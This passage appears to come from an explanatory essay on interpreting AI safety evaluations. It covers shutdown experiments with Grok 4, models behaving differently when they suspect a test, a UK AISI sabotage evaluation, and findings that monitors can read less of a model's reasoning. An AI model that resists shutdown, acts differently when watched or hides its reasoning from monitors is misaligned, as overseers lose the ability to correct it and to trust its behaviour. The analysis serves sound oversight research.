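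A trace that looks confused is therefore not enough to rule out bad motives. Järviniemi and colleagues advise treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation. Evaluators can still clarify the instructions and rerun the test, but a claimed misunderstanding needs testing like any other rationale. For the shutdown experiments, this would mean asking Grok 4 whether its instructions require it to stop and comparing the answer with what it does.

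Good behaviour is also harder to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested. UK AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 made no spontaneous attempts to sabotage safety research, but it could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they knew they were being evaluated. Similarly, a model that complies perfectly after a clarification may be doing so because it suspects a test.

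Traces may also become less useful for telling confusion from bad motives. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening in the models the institute tests before release. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. Monitors often read the agent's reasoning, and so do researchers looking for a misread instruction. If the reasoning reveals less, researchers can still change the instructions and compare the agent's behaviour, but they will have fewer clues about which instruction to change and whether the agent suspected a test.
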